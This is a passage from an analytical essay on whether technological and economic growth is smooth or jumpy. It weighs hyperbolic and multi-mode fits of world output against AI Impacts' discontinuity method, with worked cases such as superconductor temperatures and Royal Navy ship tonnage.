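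In this version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years and catches up with the old economy only in 2020, so most of the acceleration of the past two centuries is one long transition between two constant growth rates. This version fits the data slightly better than the four-term sum, but it implies that growth should still be rising. It gives growth of about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, which is further above the actual 3.7% than the sum's 4.6%.

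The forecasts differ much more than the fits. Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next transition is similar, the economy would then double every one to two and a half weeks. That range rests on only three earlier ratios, one of which compares growth among human hunters with the growth of animal brains. The qualitative difference is more reliable. As AI Impacts notes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, a forecaster who believes in modes should expect slower growth for now than the smooth curve predicts, and then perhaps a change to much faster growth.

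### How much the early data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data are too poor to show that growth was already accelerating steadily before the industrial revolution. If he is right, the good fit of a hyperbola to 12,000 years of output is little evidence of whether the industrial revolution continued an old trend or broke with it.

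Roodman's description of his series supports this concern. Its population figures before the Common Era come from a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their early estimates with the words "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Between that date and 1500 he has only two estimates of income per person, for the years 1 and 1000, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He assigns the data an uncertainty of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

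Roodman tested the effect of these errors by moving every figure down, and then up, in proportion to its uncertainty. The estimate of B changed only to 0.49 and 0.62, and the date of infinity to 2050 and 2043. This suggests that errors in a single direction have little effect on these estimates. The test does not cover errors that make the figures for some centuries too high and those for neighbouring centuries too low, which matter most here because they can hide a break or create one.

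Hanson's modes depend on uncertain data too. The hunting mode is based on two population estimates, 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. These estimates and a third, of about four million people in 10,000 BCE, lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But the half million comes from a 1984 paper that Roodman thinks contains a mistake. The paper's figures for inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people. With that number, the population would have shrunk by more than half before farming began, and there would be no hunting mode.

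The population guesses Hanson used produce a steady exponential, but the older ones he replaced produce smooth acceleration. The older estimates put the population at 125,000 a million years ago, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The doubling time falls from 233,000 years to 158,000, and then to about 58,000 in the run-up to 10,000 BCE.

The data after 1800 are also biased. Hanson used a world product series by the economist Brad De Long, who added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejected this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800. Applying it only to the years after 1800 makes the industrial break look larger than it was.

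Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who favours the continuous view, replied in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He provisionally accepted that the data can't show whether growth was speeding up in the centuries before the industrial revolution, but he disagreed about what to expect without good data. He saw one transition where theory predicts a break, from hunting and gathering to farming. Total food is roughly the food people find plus the food they make. If the amount they find is static and the amount they make is growing, the growth rate of the total changes once the amount they make becomes large. Christiano thought nobody had a comparably convincing account of why growth should be discontinuous in the past 10,000 years. He thought there were too many explanations for the industrial revolution, and that a change with very many causes begins to look continuous.

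Christiano also pointed to semiconductors, batteries, agriculture and manufacturing, where productivity has improved fairly continuously for decades or longer. Another commenter disagreed, describing most industries as a burst of fast progress followed by a plateau and often a decline. If such bursts vary enormously in size, a few of them could account for most of the whole economy's growth, and history would consist of a few large steps. Both descriptions can be accurate at different scales, so steady progress within single industries does not settle the question. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the past data as a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration, which seems fair. There is fairly good evidence for a break in the nineteenth century but poor evidence about the pattern before it.

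### How stacked S-curves can look smooth

Successive technologies, like Kurzweil's paradigms, form a series of S-curves. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, write their sum as

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

where a₀ is the starting level, aᵢ is the amount that generation i eventually adds, mᵢ is the midpoint of its rise, and wᵢ sets how long the rise takes. Each generation climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 4.4wᵢ years.

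Whether the steps are visible depends on how much the generations overlap. Suppose each new generation has ten times the ceiling of the last, and the midpoints are 20 years apart. If w is 5, each rise takes 22 years, and the sum stays within about 3% of a pure exponential. Hardly any real dataset would be precise enough to show the separate generations. If w is 2, each rise takes nine years. Growth then slows to about 2% a year on the plateaus and exceeds 20% a year during the rises, and the ratio of the sum to the exponential varies by a factor of two.

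The timing of the generations also determines which smooth curve their sum resembles. Equal gaps between generations give an exponential. If the gaps shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time still grows without limit, and the result resembles a double exponential. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the result resembles a hyperbola. An accelerating curve can therefore fit the data well even if every technology slowed down and stopped. The fitted curve will also keep rising after the last technology, even if nothing replaces it.

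Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limit, and then a better one replaced it. The last levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop faster aircraft. This account is a rough understanding rather than a fitted model, but the plateau is not in doubt. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier acceleration would have predicted far higher speeds.

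Forecasters can know that growth comes in S-curves without knowing when the current one will flatten. The same essay describes how the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates in some countries were about to level off, while they kept falling at the same pace. Airspeed was easier to forecast in principle, because an engineer could calculate an engine's limit and an economist could ask who would pay for the next engine.

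### The freedom to add phases

An analyst who can add phases without limit can fit any record. Each exponential in a sum adds two constants, each S-curve adds three, and each extra straight segment adds two if the analyst also chooses its date. Jin and colleagues fitted their equation to 60 yearly running totals of notable AI systems, which measure activity rather than capability. With three waves of AI, the model needs ten constants. Their fit has the current wave growing fastest around 2024 and declining around 2035 to 2040, unless a fundamental innovation appears. That condition makes the forecast very hard to refute, because any later growth can count as a new wave.

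Christiano objected that it is unfair to compare only the best-fitting series of exponentials with the best-fitting smooth curve. Even if "a few exponentials" and "one smooth curve" are equally plausible as general ideas, the first has to divide its probability among far more combinations of rates and dates, so any particular combination starts out less likely than a particular smooth curve. The other commenter accepted this but replied that one can be confident that history contained a few great shifts without being confident in any specific list of them.

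Hanson's model passes a simple version of this test. The sum of four exponentials has eight constants and a hyperbola has three. With 54 independent data points, five more constants would improve the BIC if they reduced the typical error by more than about 17%, and Hanson's model reduced the average error by 82%. However, the data points are far from independent. The model's errors rise and fall in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, and many of the early estimates share the same few sources. The average error of 1.8% is also much smaller than the uncertainty of the ancient data, so the model is partly fitting the guesswork of earlier scholars.

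Supporters of the phase view disagree on the phases, which weakens their case. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found strong evidence for equal amounts across countries and periods. Hanson's four-term sum has modern transitions in 1730 and 1903, while his preferred model has only one, centred on 2020. Productivity and total output need not change together, but these analyses differ even on the curve that growth follows within a phase.

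Evidence from outside the fitted series can limit this freedom. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses such evidence for world output. Before about 1880, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, and growth accelerated. Then families began to have fewer children as output rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Theories based on ideas therefore predict that acceleration would stop soon afterwards, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% or so a year since about 1900. The date of this break comes from birth records rather than the output curve. Electronics likewise gives independent grounds for dating a break in computing to the 1940s, but the acceleration of 1985 still has no such independent explanation.

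## The case for measuring jumps against a simple trend

An analyst who chooses growth phases after seeing the data can treat any jump as the boundary between two phases, and one who prefers smooth acceleration can look for a curve that fits the jump. Supporters of a third view give up most of that choice. They assume a linear or exponential trend, compare each new data point with it using the same rules for every technology, and count a point as a jump if it arrives far earlier than the trend predicts.

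The main example is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), which examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, chess programs and the speed of transatlantic messages.

### Progress counted in years

AI Impacts defines the size of a discontinuity as the time the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the time that actually passed. Its worked example is a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For any linear trend,

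discontinuity = (new level − last level) / yearly gain − years since the last point

and for an exponential trend,

discontinuity = ln(new level / last level) / growth rate − years since the last point

Because the time since the last record is subtracted, a late catch-up does not count as a jump. If a record stands still for a century and then rises by exactly a century's worth of progress, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

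Measuring jumps in years lets us compare ships with superconductors, but it shows how early a gain came rather than how big it was. In 1884 the Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built, though it was only 6% taller than Lincoln Cathedral had been in 1311. That was still a discontinuity of 106 years, because the record had risen by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BCE.

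### The rules for choosing a trend

At each new point, a researcher uses only the earlier points to decide what the trend had been. The researcher treats the trend as linear or exponential unless the data are very clearly something else, and does not search for a curve that fits better. Records that don't curve upward usually count as linear, but in doubtful cases the researcher leans towards exponential. The rate of progress is the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period, rather than the slope of a best-fitting line.

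One surprising point does not change the trend, because it may be a single lucky advance. After two discontinuities in a row, the researcher accepts that growth has become faster and starts a new trend at the third fast point. Some points help establish a trend but can't count as discontinuities, usually because fewer than two points come before them, earlier data are probably missing, or their values are too uncertain.

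A point can pass the ten-year threshold without being very surprising. The record of book production in Western Europe, for example, has one point every 50 or 100 years, so a noisy value can easily land a century ahead of the trend. Grace (2020) therefore judged whether each discontinuity in *Discontinuous progress in history* was a clear departure from an established trend, which AI Impacts calls a "robust" discontinuity. The less clear the earlier trend, the larger the jump has to be. None of the five discontinuities in book production was robust, including the one that followed the printing press.

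### Why a default helps

Analysts can normally use only two trend shapes, so they can't make a jump disappear by finding an equation that passes through it. The trend used to measure a jump ends at the previous data point, so the jump can't distort it, whereas it would distort a line fitted to the whole record. Anyone at the time could have made the same extrapolation, so the size of a discontinuity is also the error of a simple forecast.

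The default was not fully independent of the data, however. Several people worked on the project from 2015 to 2019, and their methods varied. AI Impacts tried to make the case studies consistent in 2019, and its written rules describe the practice of that December, when the researchers had already seen many of the records. The rules therefore limit researchers' freedom to treat each technology differently more than their freedom to choose a method after seeing the data.

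### What the investigation found

The table shows the results for all 38 trends. The last column counts discontinuities that are both large and robust.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of all trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

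In an average trend, 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities, but they accounted for about 14% of the trend's total progress. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38%.

Ten events produced these 14 discontinuities, since one event can affect several trends. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

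The researchers picked cases that looked discontinuous, so these percentages do not show how often technologies in general jump. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching the web for images of abrupt graphs, then studied those they could find data for. AI Impacts describes its results as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The selection makes the negative results more informative. Even among these cases, 18 trends had no discontinuity of ten years or more, including chess program ratings, particle accelerator energy and transatlantic cable capacity.

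Discontinuities were also more common in one kind of measure. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 came from 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful qualities other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. A forecaster should therefore expect fewer jumps in a broad measure of performance than in a single specification.

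Some of the jumps came from steady progress that had not yet counted towards the record. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, a discontinuity of 351 years. Grace estimates that if an aeroplane could have crossed in 1903 at the Wright brothers' top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Grace also argues that the missile's jump in transatlantic speed was predictable from the trend in rockets, because a ballistic missile can't reach the other side of an ocean unless it travels extremely fast.

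The investigation changed its researchers' minds about how common large discontinuities are. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called discontinuities of more than ten years rare and listed about five verified examples. By 2020 Grace thought they were more common, though still not very common, partly because the more systematic method had picked up many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph.

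### When a jump and a slope break arrive together

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose from about 4 kelvin (K) in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, an average of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 K. The 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but came after one year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts it as a 140-year discontinuity. Progress then continued at 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old rate.

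The airspeed record shows the same combination of a jump and faster growth on a smaller scale. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, this was a 19-year discontinuity, and average annual growth rose from 16 miles per hour before the flight to 129 from then until 1965.

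Grace found a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace took this as a sign, still to be checked, that a jump makes further fast progress more likely. But some of the overlap is arithmetic, because a sharp increase in slope can pass the ten-year threshold without a jump in level. If the superconductor temperature record had simply started rising by 5.7 K a year in 1986, the next year's record would already have been 13 years ahead of the old trend. The size of the first gain distinguishes a change in slope from a jump in level, which the size of the discontinuity in years can't do. In 1987 the record rose by ten times what the new slope would have added in a year, so superconductors had both a change in slope and a jump in level.

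A faster rate does not necessarily last. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* notes that the previous record for superconductors not under extreme pressure had stood for more than 30 years. That record, set in 1993, was 133 K, and Sabine's Newsletter gives the new one as 151 K. The record therefore rose by an average of less than 0.6 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. A forecaster who extended the trend of 5.7 K a year for 30 years from 1993 would have predicted about 304 K, warmer than a normal room.

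### Smooth acceleration that looks like jumps

The default can also create jumps where none occurred. Suppose a technology follows a smooth double exponential whose growth rate starts at 0.10 and rises by 2% a year, and a new record appears every ten years. An analyst who assumes an exponential trend from year 0 finds that the records in years 80 and 90 are 11 and 12 years early. After two discontinuities in a row, the analyst starts a new, faster trend, and so has recorded two jumps and a slope break that never happened. With a new record every year, no point in the first century would be more than a year and a half early, so the error comes from combining sparse data with the wrong curve.

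A careful researcher might notice the curvature and decline to call these jumps robust, but the problem probably still affects the larger count of 88. Ten of the trends looked linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten contained discontinuities, compared with only about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape. A real jump can change the apparent shape of a trend, which may explain part of this difference, but a poorly fitting default would produce the same pattern. Fitting a hyperbola to the warship records, an extreme case, removes all 17 of their discontinuities.

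### The judgement that remains

Researchers still had to decide where each trend began. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single linear trend. It found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when the same data were divided into several linear trends. Grace explains that the new records came so close together that none was far ahead of the average progress since the first record. Several were far ahead of shorter, more recent trends.

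The Eiffel Tower shows how much such decisions can change a result. In 1889 it was about 10,000 years ahead of trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead for the tallest free-standing structure still in existence. Two cathedrals had broken the record for existing structures by a few metres each, in 1874 and 1876. Both counted as large discontinuities, so the researchers had already started a new trend of about 2.2 metres a year for that series. For the tallest structure ever built, they were still using the average since 10,000 BCE.

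Even the choice between the two default shapes, linear and exponential, can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead of a linear trend but would have been only about 33 years ahead of an exponential one over the same period. In AI Impacts' data, the same change also reduces the leads of the second telegraph cable, the Paris Gun, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile to less than a hundred years, so half of the ten headline events would no longer count as large. All ten would still be more than ten years early, so the evidence that these jumps happened is much stronger than the evidence for their exact size.

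## How a fitted curve can hide a jump

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a real jump for smooth acceleration. An accelerating curve fitted across a jump can split the jump into two moderate misses, as a straight line does.

### A tenfold jump inside a double exponential

Take an invented technology whose performance grows by 0.02 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or 4.7% a year. In year 80 performance jumps tenfold, which adds 1.0 to the logarithm, and then growth continues at 4.7%. Growth never speeds up except at that one moment. Yet the following double exponential passes exactly through the record in years 0, 50 and 100:

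log₁₀ y = −1 + 2^(t/50)

| Year | Actual log₁₀ performance | Curve | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | +0.09 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 1.50 | 1.83 | −0.33 |
| 80, just before the jump | 1.60 | 2.03 | −0.43 |
| 80, just after the jump | 2.60 | 2.03 | +0.57 |
| 90 | 2.80 | 2.48 | +0.32 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 4.00 | 7.00 | −3.00 |

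With one data point a year, this curve accounts for 95% of the variance in log performance over the first century, and a least-squares fit would do slightly better. Performance is a little over a third of the curve's value just before the jump and 3.7 times the curve's value just after. Neither point would stand out in data as rough as Nordhaus's for early computing machines, even though the difference between their residuals is the whole tenfold jump.

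The fitted curve also makes the jump look smaller in years. At the old rate of 0.02 a year, a gain of 1.0 takes 50 years, so the jump is a 50-year discontinuity. The fitted curve is much steeper by then, climbing from 1.6 to 2.6 in 23 years. Just before the jump the record is 11 years behind the curve, and just after it is 12 years ahead. An analyst who looks only at the lead over the fitted curve would report a discontinuity of about 12 years.

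This shrinkage gets worse later in the record. On the fitted curve, a tenfold gain equals 50 years of progress in year 0 but only eight and a half years in year 150. If a technology kept producing jumps of the same size, each would seem less important than the last.

The jump also makes the forecast wrong. The curve can match the later points only by continuing to accelerate, so its growth rate rises from 3.2% a year at the start to 13.6% in year 100, while the technology is still growing by 4.7% a year. The curve is exactly right in year 100 but a thousand times too high by year 150.

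### Two checks that bring the jump back

One way to check for a jump is to compare each residual with the one before it. In this example, the residual rises by 0.98 between years 79 and 80, and no other yearly change is larger than 0.04. A poorly chosen smooth curve drifts away from the data gradually, while a jump moves the residual all at once, so a jump is much easier to see in these changes than in the residuals themselves.

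Measurement error makes this check less decisive. If each point has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the change between two points has a standard deviation of σ√2. With σ = 0.2, a typical error of about 60%, the tenfold jump is 3.5 standard deviations. With errors of about a factor of three, it is only 1.5, which is inconclusive. Averaging five residuals on each side of the jump would raise this above three, if the errors are independent and the analyst allows for the trend within each group. Searching a whole record also produces false alarms, because about one in a hundred changes should exceed 2.5 standard deviations by chance.

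The other check is to fit the curve only to data from before the suspected jump. In the example, the points from year 0 to year 79 lie on a straight line. The best-fitting double exponential for those years has almost no acceleration and is practically the same line. It gives 1.6 for year 80, so the jump is again about 50 years. The analyst can therefore find the jump with a double exponential by leaving the later points out of the fit. AI Impacts' standing rules apply this check to every new point, so nobody has to suspect a jump in advance.

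When an analyst fits the curve only to earlier data, a short or noisy record leaves the amount of acceleration uncertain. The forecast should then be a range, and a moderate jump may fall inside it. The check also fails if the analyst chose the curve family after looking at the full record, because the later points then influence the forecast even though they are not in the fit.

### Gaps in the record

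Both checks need data from close to the jump. If the only measurements of the invented technology came from years 0, 50 and 100, the double exponential would fit perfectly and leave no residuals. Measurements every 25 years would leave one noticeable residual, −0.33 in year 75, before the jump.

A simple trend does better here, but it can't fully solve the problem. From year 75 to year 100 the logarithm rises by 1.5, which would have taken 75 years at the old rate. Subtracting the 25 years that passed gives the correct discontinuity of 50 years. But the two points would be the same if the growth rate had tripled in year 75 and stayed at that level, with no jump, so they show how much extra progress occurred but not when.

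Filling gaps by interpolation makes this worse, because it makes an unseen step look like several years of steady growth. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) avoided this in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which compiled yearly records for 26 technologies, including lamps, printers, computer storage and car batteries. If a later source confirmed that performance had not changed, they filled the intervening years with the old value. If it had changed at some unknown date, they left those years blank, which left 97 of 901 yearly values missing.

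Some of these technologies improved so rarely that a sparse record would hide every jump. Optical storage went almost 11 years between improvements on average, and the average improvement was about 3.6-fold. With one data point per decade, that could look like steady growth of 12% a year.

Sood and colleagues also built a forecasting model in which performance stays flat for a time and then steps up. They fitted it and several smooth curves to 25 of the technologies, held back the last five years of data, and compared the forecasts. The median error, on a logarithmic scale and without extra explanatory variables, was 0.20 for the step model, 0.31 for the Gompertz curve and 0.45 for an exponential. The Gompertz curve is a double exponential turned upside down so that growth slows towards a ceiling.

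These results support the idea that product records move in steps, but are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast them. Predicting no change for five years gave an error of 0.24, almost as low as the step model's. The data are also record series, which rise in steps even when the underlying engineering improves steadily.

### The Royal Navy's largest ships

In one real case, fitting a suitable hyperbola to the record of warship tonnage makes a long list of jumps disappear. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest class, first-rate line-of-battle ships, which fought in long lines and exchanged broadsides. Larger ships were harder to sink and carried more guns, so the Navy had a lasting reason to increase their size.

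The measure is builder's old measurement, which estimates a ship's cargo capacity from its length and width in feet:

tonnage = (length − 3/5 × width) × width × (width / 2) / 94

Record tonnage rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 8,946 in 1876. AI Impacts treated growth as linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards, and listed eleven discontinuities. One of them, the Britannia of 1762, was a jump of 9.6 years' worth of progress, which reaches ten years only when rounded up.

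AI Impacts then tried a hyperbola. It plotted 1/tonnage³ against time and found that the points lay close to a straight line sloping down towards zero. If 1/tonnage³ falls by the same amount every year, tonnage follows the hyperbola in the table of curve families, with k = 1/3. The discontinuity formula keeps its usual form, with 1/tonnage³ in place of tonnage:

discontinuity = (1/last³ − 1/new³) / yearly fall − years since the last record

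The same formula works for any other power. The table compares AI Impacts' original results with the discontinuities under 1/tonnage³ and 1/tonnage. The last two columns are newly calculated from the record tonnages, using the average yearly fall from 1637 to the previous record for each ship. Negative numbers mean a ship arrived late.

| Ship | Launched | Tons | Linear or exponential trend | 1/tonnage³ | 1/tonnage |
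|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Sovereign | 1701 | 1,883 | 11 years | 0 | 5 |
| Royal George | 1756 | 2,047 | 13 | −2 | 4 |
| Britannia | 1762 | 2,116 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Ville de Paris | 1795 | 2,351 | 31 | 7 | 17 |
| Hibernia | 1804 | 2,530 | 25 | 3 | 12 |
| Queen | 1839 | 3,104 | 41 | 8 | 26 |
| Duke of Wellington | 1852 | 3,759 | 41 | −1 | 21 |
| Victoria | 1859 | 4,116 | 12 | −1 | 5 |
| Warrior | 1860 | 6,039 | 77 | 7 | 37 |
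| Minotaur | 1863 | 6,643 | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Inflexible | 1876 | 8,946 | 33 | −11 | 4 |

No ship is ten years early when the trend is fitted to 1/tonnage³. AI Impacts' text puts the Warrior nine years early, but the listed tonnages give seven. Fitting the trend to 1/tonnage instead brings back five discontinuities: the Ville de Paris, Hibernia, Queen, Duke of Wellington and Warrior. Both curves are hyperbolas fitted to the same ships. The Inflexible shows the effect of the choice of curve most clearly, since it is 33 years early on an exponential trend and 11 years late on the steeper hyperbola.

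The hyperbola based on 1/tonnage³ fits the data better than the one based on 1/tonnage. A straight line through 1/tonnage from 1637 to 1855 gives a record of about 2,600 tons for 1786, when the largest ship measured 2,175. A line through 1/tonnage³ over the same period gives 2,142 tons, an error of less than 2%. AI Impacts had a good reason to prefer the cube, but the comparison shows that the "no jumps" result applies to one particular power rather than to hyperbolic growth in general.

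Sparse data would have made the steeper hyperbola look even better. Suppose the only records after 1832 were the Queen in 1839 and the Minotaur in 1863. The hyperbola would reach the Minotaur's size within about three months of the correct date. But on a logarithmic scale, nearly half the growth between those two ships came in a single step in 1860, when the Warrior followed the 4,236-ton Howe.

### Why a singularity limits the size of a jump

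A falling straight line eventually reaches zero. When 1/tonnage³ reaches zero, tonnage is infinite, and in 1855 the trend pointed to this happening in about 1869. Every finite size lies on the curve before that date. A ship launched in 1858 therefore couldn't be more than about 11 years early, however large it was. In symbols, if T is the date of the singularity,

largest possible discontinuity at date t = T − t

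The limit on the score shrinks by a year every year. By the time the Navy launched the Warrior, the extra records had moved the estimated singularity to 1871, but the highest possible score was still only 11 years. A few years later, no ship could have passed the ten-year threshold, however large it was. The absence of large discontinuities near the end of the record therefore follows from the equation and is not evidence that ships were growing smoothly.

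The Great Eastern, a passenger steamship launched in 1858, shows how severe this limit can be. It measured 22,990 tons, about six times as much as the largest warship. AI Impacts has no long record of the largest ships of every kind, so it compares the Great Eastern with the trend in the Navy's largest ships. The world's largest ship can never be smaller than the Navy's largest, and it was only slightly larger in 1855, when the liner Persia measured 3,996 tons and the warship Marlborough 3,853. The world record had therefore probably not been growing much faster than the Navy's.

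The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. An infinitely large ship launched in the same year would have been only 25 days further ahead of the hyperbola. The result changes greatly when the calculation is repeated using hyperbolas with different powers.

| Trend | Warships at least ten years early | Warrior | Great Eastern | Singularity, as estimated in 1855 |
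|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, then exponential | 10 | 77 years | 416 years | None |
| 1/tonnage | 5 | 37 | 115 | 1997 |
| 1/tonnage² | 3 | 17 | 36 | 1895 |
| 1/tonnage³ | 0 | 7 | 11 | 1869 |

The curves nearly agree when the jump is measured in tons instead of years. Extended from 1855 to 1858, the exponential gives a largest ship of about 3,900 tons and the steepest hyperbola about 4,170. The Great Eastern was 5.9 times as large as the first figure and 5.5 times as large as the second. Its lead over the hyperbola is short in years because that curve soon rises so steeply that it reaches the ship's size within a few years.

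The Warrior is a similar case. It was 43% larger than the Howe, which was launched earlier the same year, when the hyperbola was growing by about 3% a year. An analyst who uses a curve with a singularity should therefore report the ratio of actual to predicted performance alongside the discontinuity in years, because the ratio stays meaningful as the curve approaches the singularity.

Both jumps also still appear when measured against a faster exponential. AI Impacts used a trend that averages growth back to 1637, which is slower than growth in the decades just before these ships. At the average rate since 1832, about 1.6% a year, the Warrior is still 22 years early and the Great Eastern is 112 years early.

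### Was the hyperbola the true process?

If ship size really grew hyperbolically, the hyperbola hides no jumps, and the long list of discontinuities is an artifact of using the wrong standard, an exponential trend. AI Impacts considers this plausible, although it knows of no reason why ship size in particular should be hyperbolic.

The reply has some support in the early data. The estimated date of the singularity moved a lot at first, from 1773 (using records up to 1701) to 1836 (using records up to 1737). It then stayed between 1850 and 1875 for fits to records ending anywhere from 1786 to just before the Warrior. A simple exponential did much worse over the same period, because growth was clearly speeding up. Some of the stability in the estimated date comes from averaging over a long period, which gives each new ship little influence, but the curve did describe two centuries of records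 with small errors.

The causes of the individual jumps also support the hyperbola in some cases. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in the Ville de Paris, the Hibernia or the Queen, though they are 25 to 41 years ahead of the simpler trends. Each was only 7% to 15% larger than the previous record. Since no invention explains these jumps, it is reasonable to treat them mostly as ordinary steps in an accelerating trend. The Duke of Wellington is a less clear case because it was the Navy's first steam-powered ship of the line. In 1852 the shipyard cut the unfinished hull apart and lengthened it by 30 feet to fit the engine.

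The jump at the Warrior has a more convincing cause: its hull was iron, and wooden ships were close to their structural limit. The wooden frigate Mersey, launched in 1858, was 336 feet long, and its length and heavy machinery strained the hull until the seams opened. The Warrior's designers adapted the Mersey's hull for iron and built a ship 420 feet long. A wooden ship of that size would probably have failed, even if a curve fitted to earlier wooden ships had predicted one.

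Armour doesn't explain the size nearly as well. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Warrior (1860); Warship; Frigate; Broadside ironclad*, Britain built the Warrior in reply to the Gloire, a French ironclad with a wooden hull. The Gloire had armour of similar thickness but was only 256 feet long and weighed about 5,500 tons, compared with more than 9,000 for the Warrior. Naval Gazing (2019) describes the Gloire as a conventional battleship with armour in place of some of its guns, whereas the Warrior's designers started from scratch to make the best use of the new technologies.

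Iron made the jump possible but did not determine when it came or how large it was. In *Building a Warrior*, McTavish dates the Navy's move from wooden to iron construction to the years 1845 to 1860. The iron passenger ship Great Britain, launched in 1843, already measured 3,443 tons, more than any warship of the time. The Navy was therefore late in adopting a known material for the Warrior, and rivalry with France hurried it along. The Navy also began two smaller iron ships in 1859, each weighing about 6,100 tons, so iron hulls did not require it to build ships as large as the Warrior. The Warrior cost almost twice as much as a wooden ship of the line.

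Builder's old measurement might exaggerate the Warrior's jump, because it ignores depth and steamships were longer for their width than sailing ships. AI Impacts therefore checked displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. By that measure the Warrior was 31% heavier than the previous record instead of 43% larger, and 59 years early instead of 77. The jump is smaller but still the largest among the warships. Part of it also comes from a switch to another type of ship, which could not have been predicted from a curve fitted to the older type. The Warrior was a 40-gun frigate that the Admiralty did not intend for the line of battle, while the Howe was a traditional line-of-battle ship with 121 guns.

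Most likely, ship size did accelerate, the smaller discontinuities mostly reflect that acceleration, and the Warrior was a jump on top of it. One could still argue that hyperbolic growth consists of changes like the one from wood to iron, each arriving when the curve predicts, but the later ships count against this. The Inflexible measured 8,946 tons and was launched seven years after the estimated singularity, when the equation no longer gives a finite size. AI Impacts notes that money sometimes limited the size of ironclads, and such a limit can end hyperbolic growth at any time.

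The Great Eastern was a jump that other builders didn't follow. The ship had an unusual double iron hull and an unusual combination of paddle wheels, propeller and sails, and it lost money. AI Impacts attributes its size to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. Extrapolated from 1855, the steepest hyperbola reaches that size by 1869, and the exponential not until 2274. The first ship with a larger gross tonnage, the Celtic, appeared in 1901. The curve in 1/tonnage² comes closest of the four, at 1894, but nobody in 1858 had a reason to choose it.

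## Whether past data can tell the rival curves apart

The number of jumps in ship size depends heavily on which curve is fitted, so a forecaster needs a way to choose between curves. The usual method is to fit several to the same data and score them. Nagy and colleagues did this for their six records of information technology and could reject the plain exponential but could not rank the others.

### Six records and four curves

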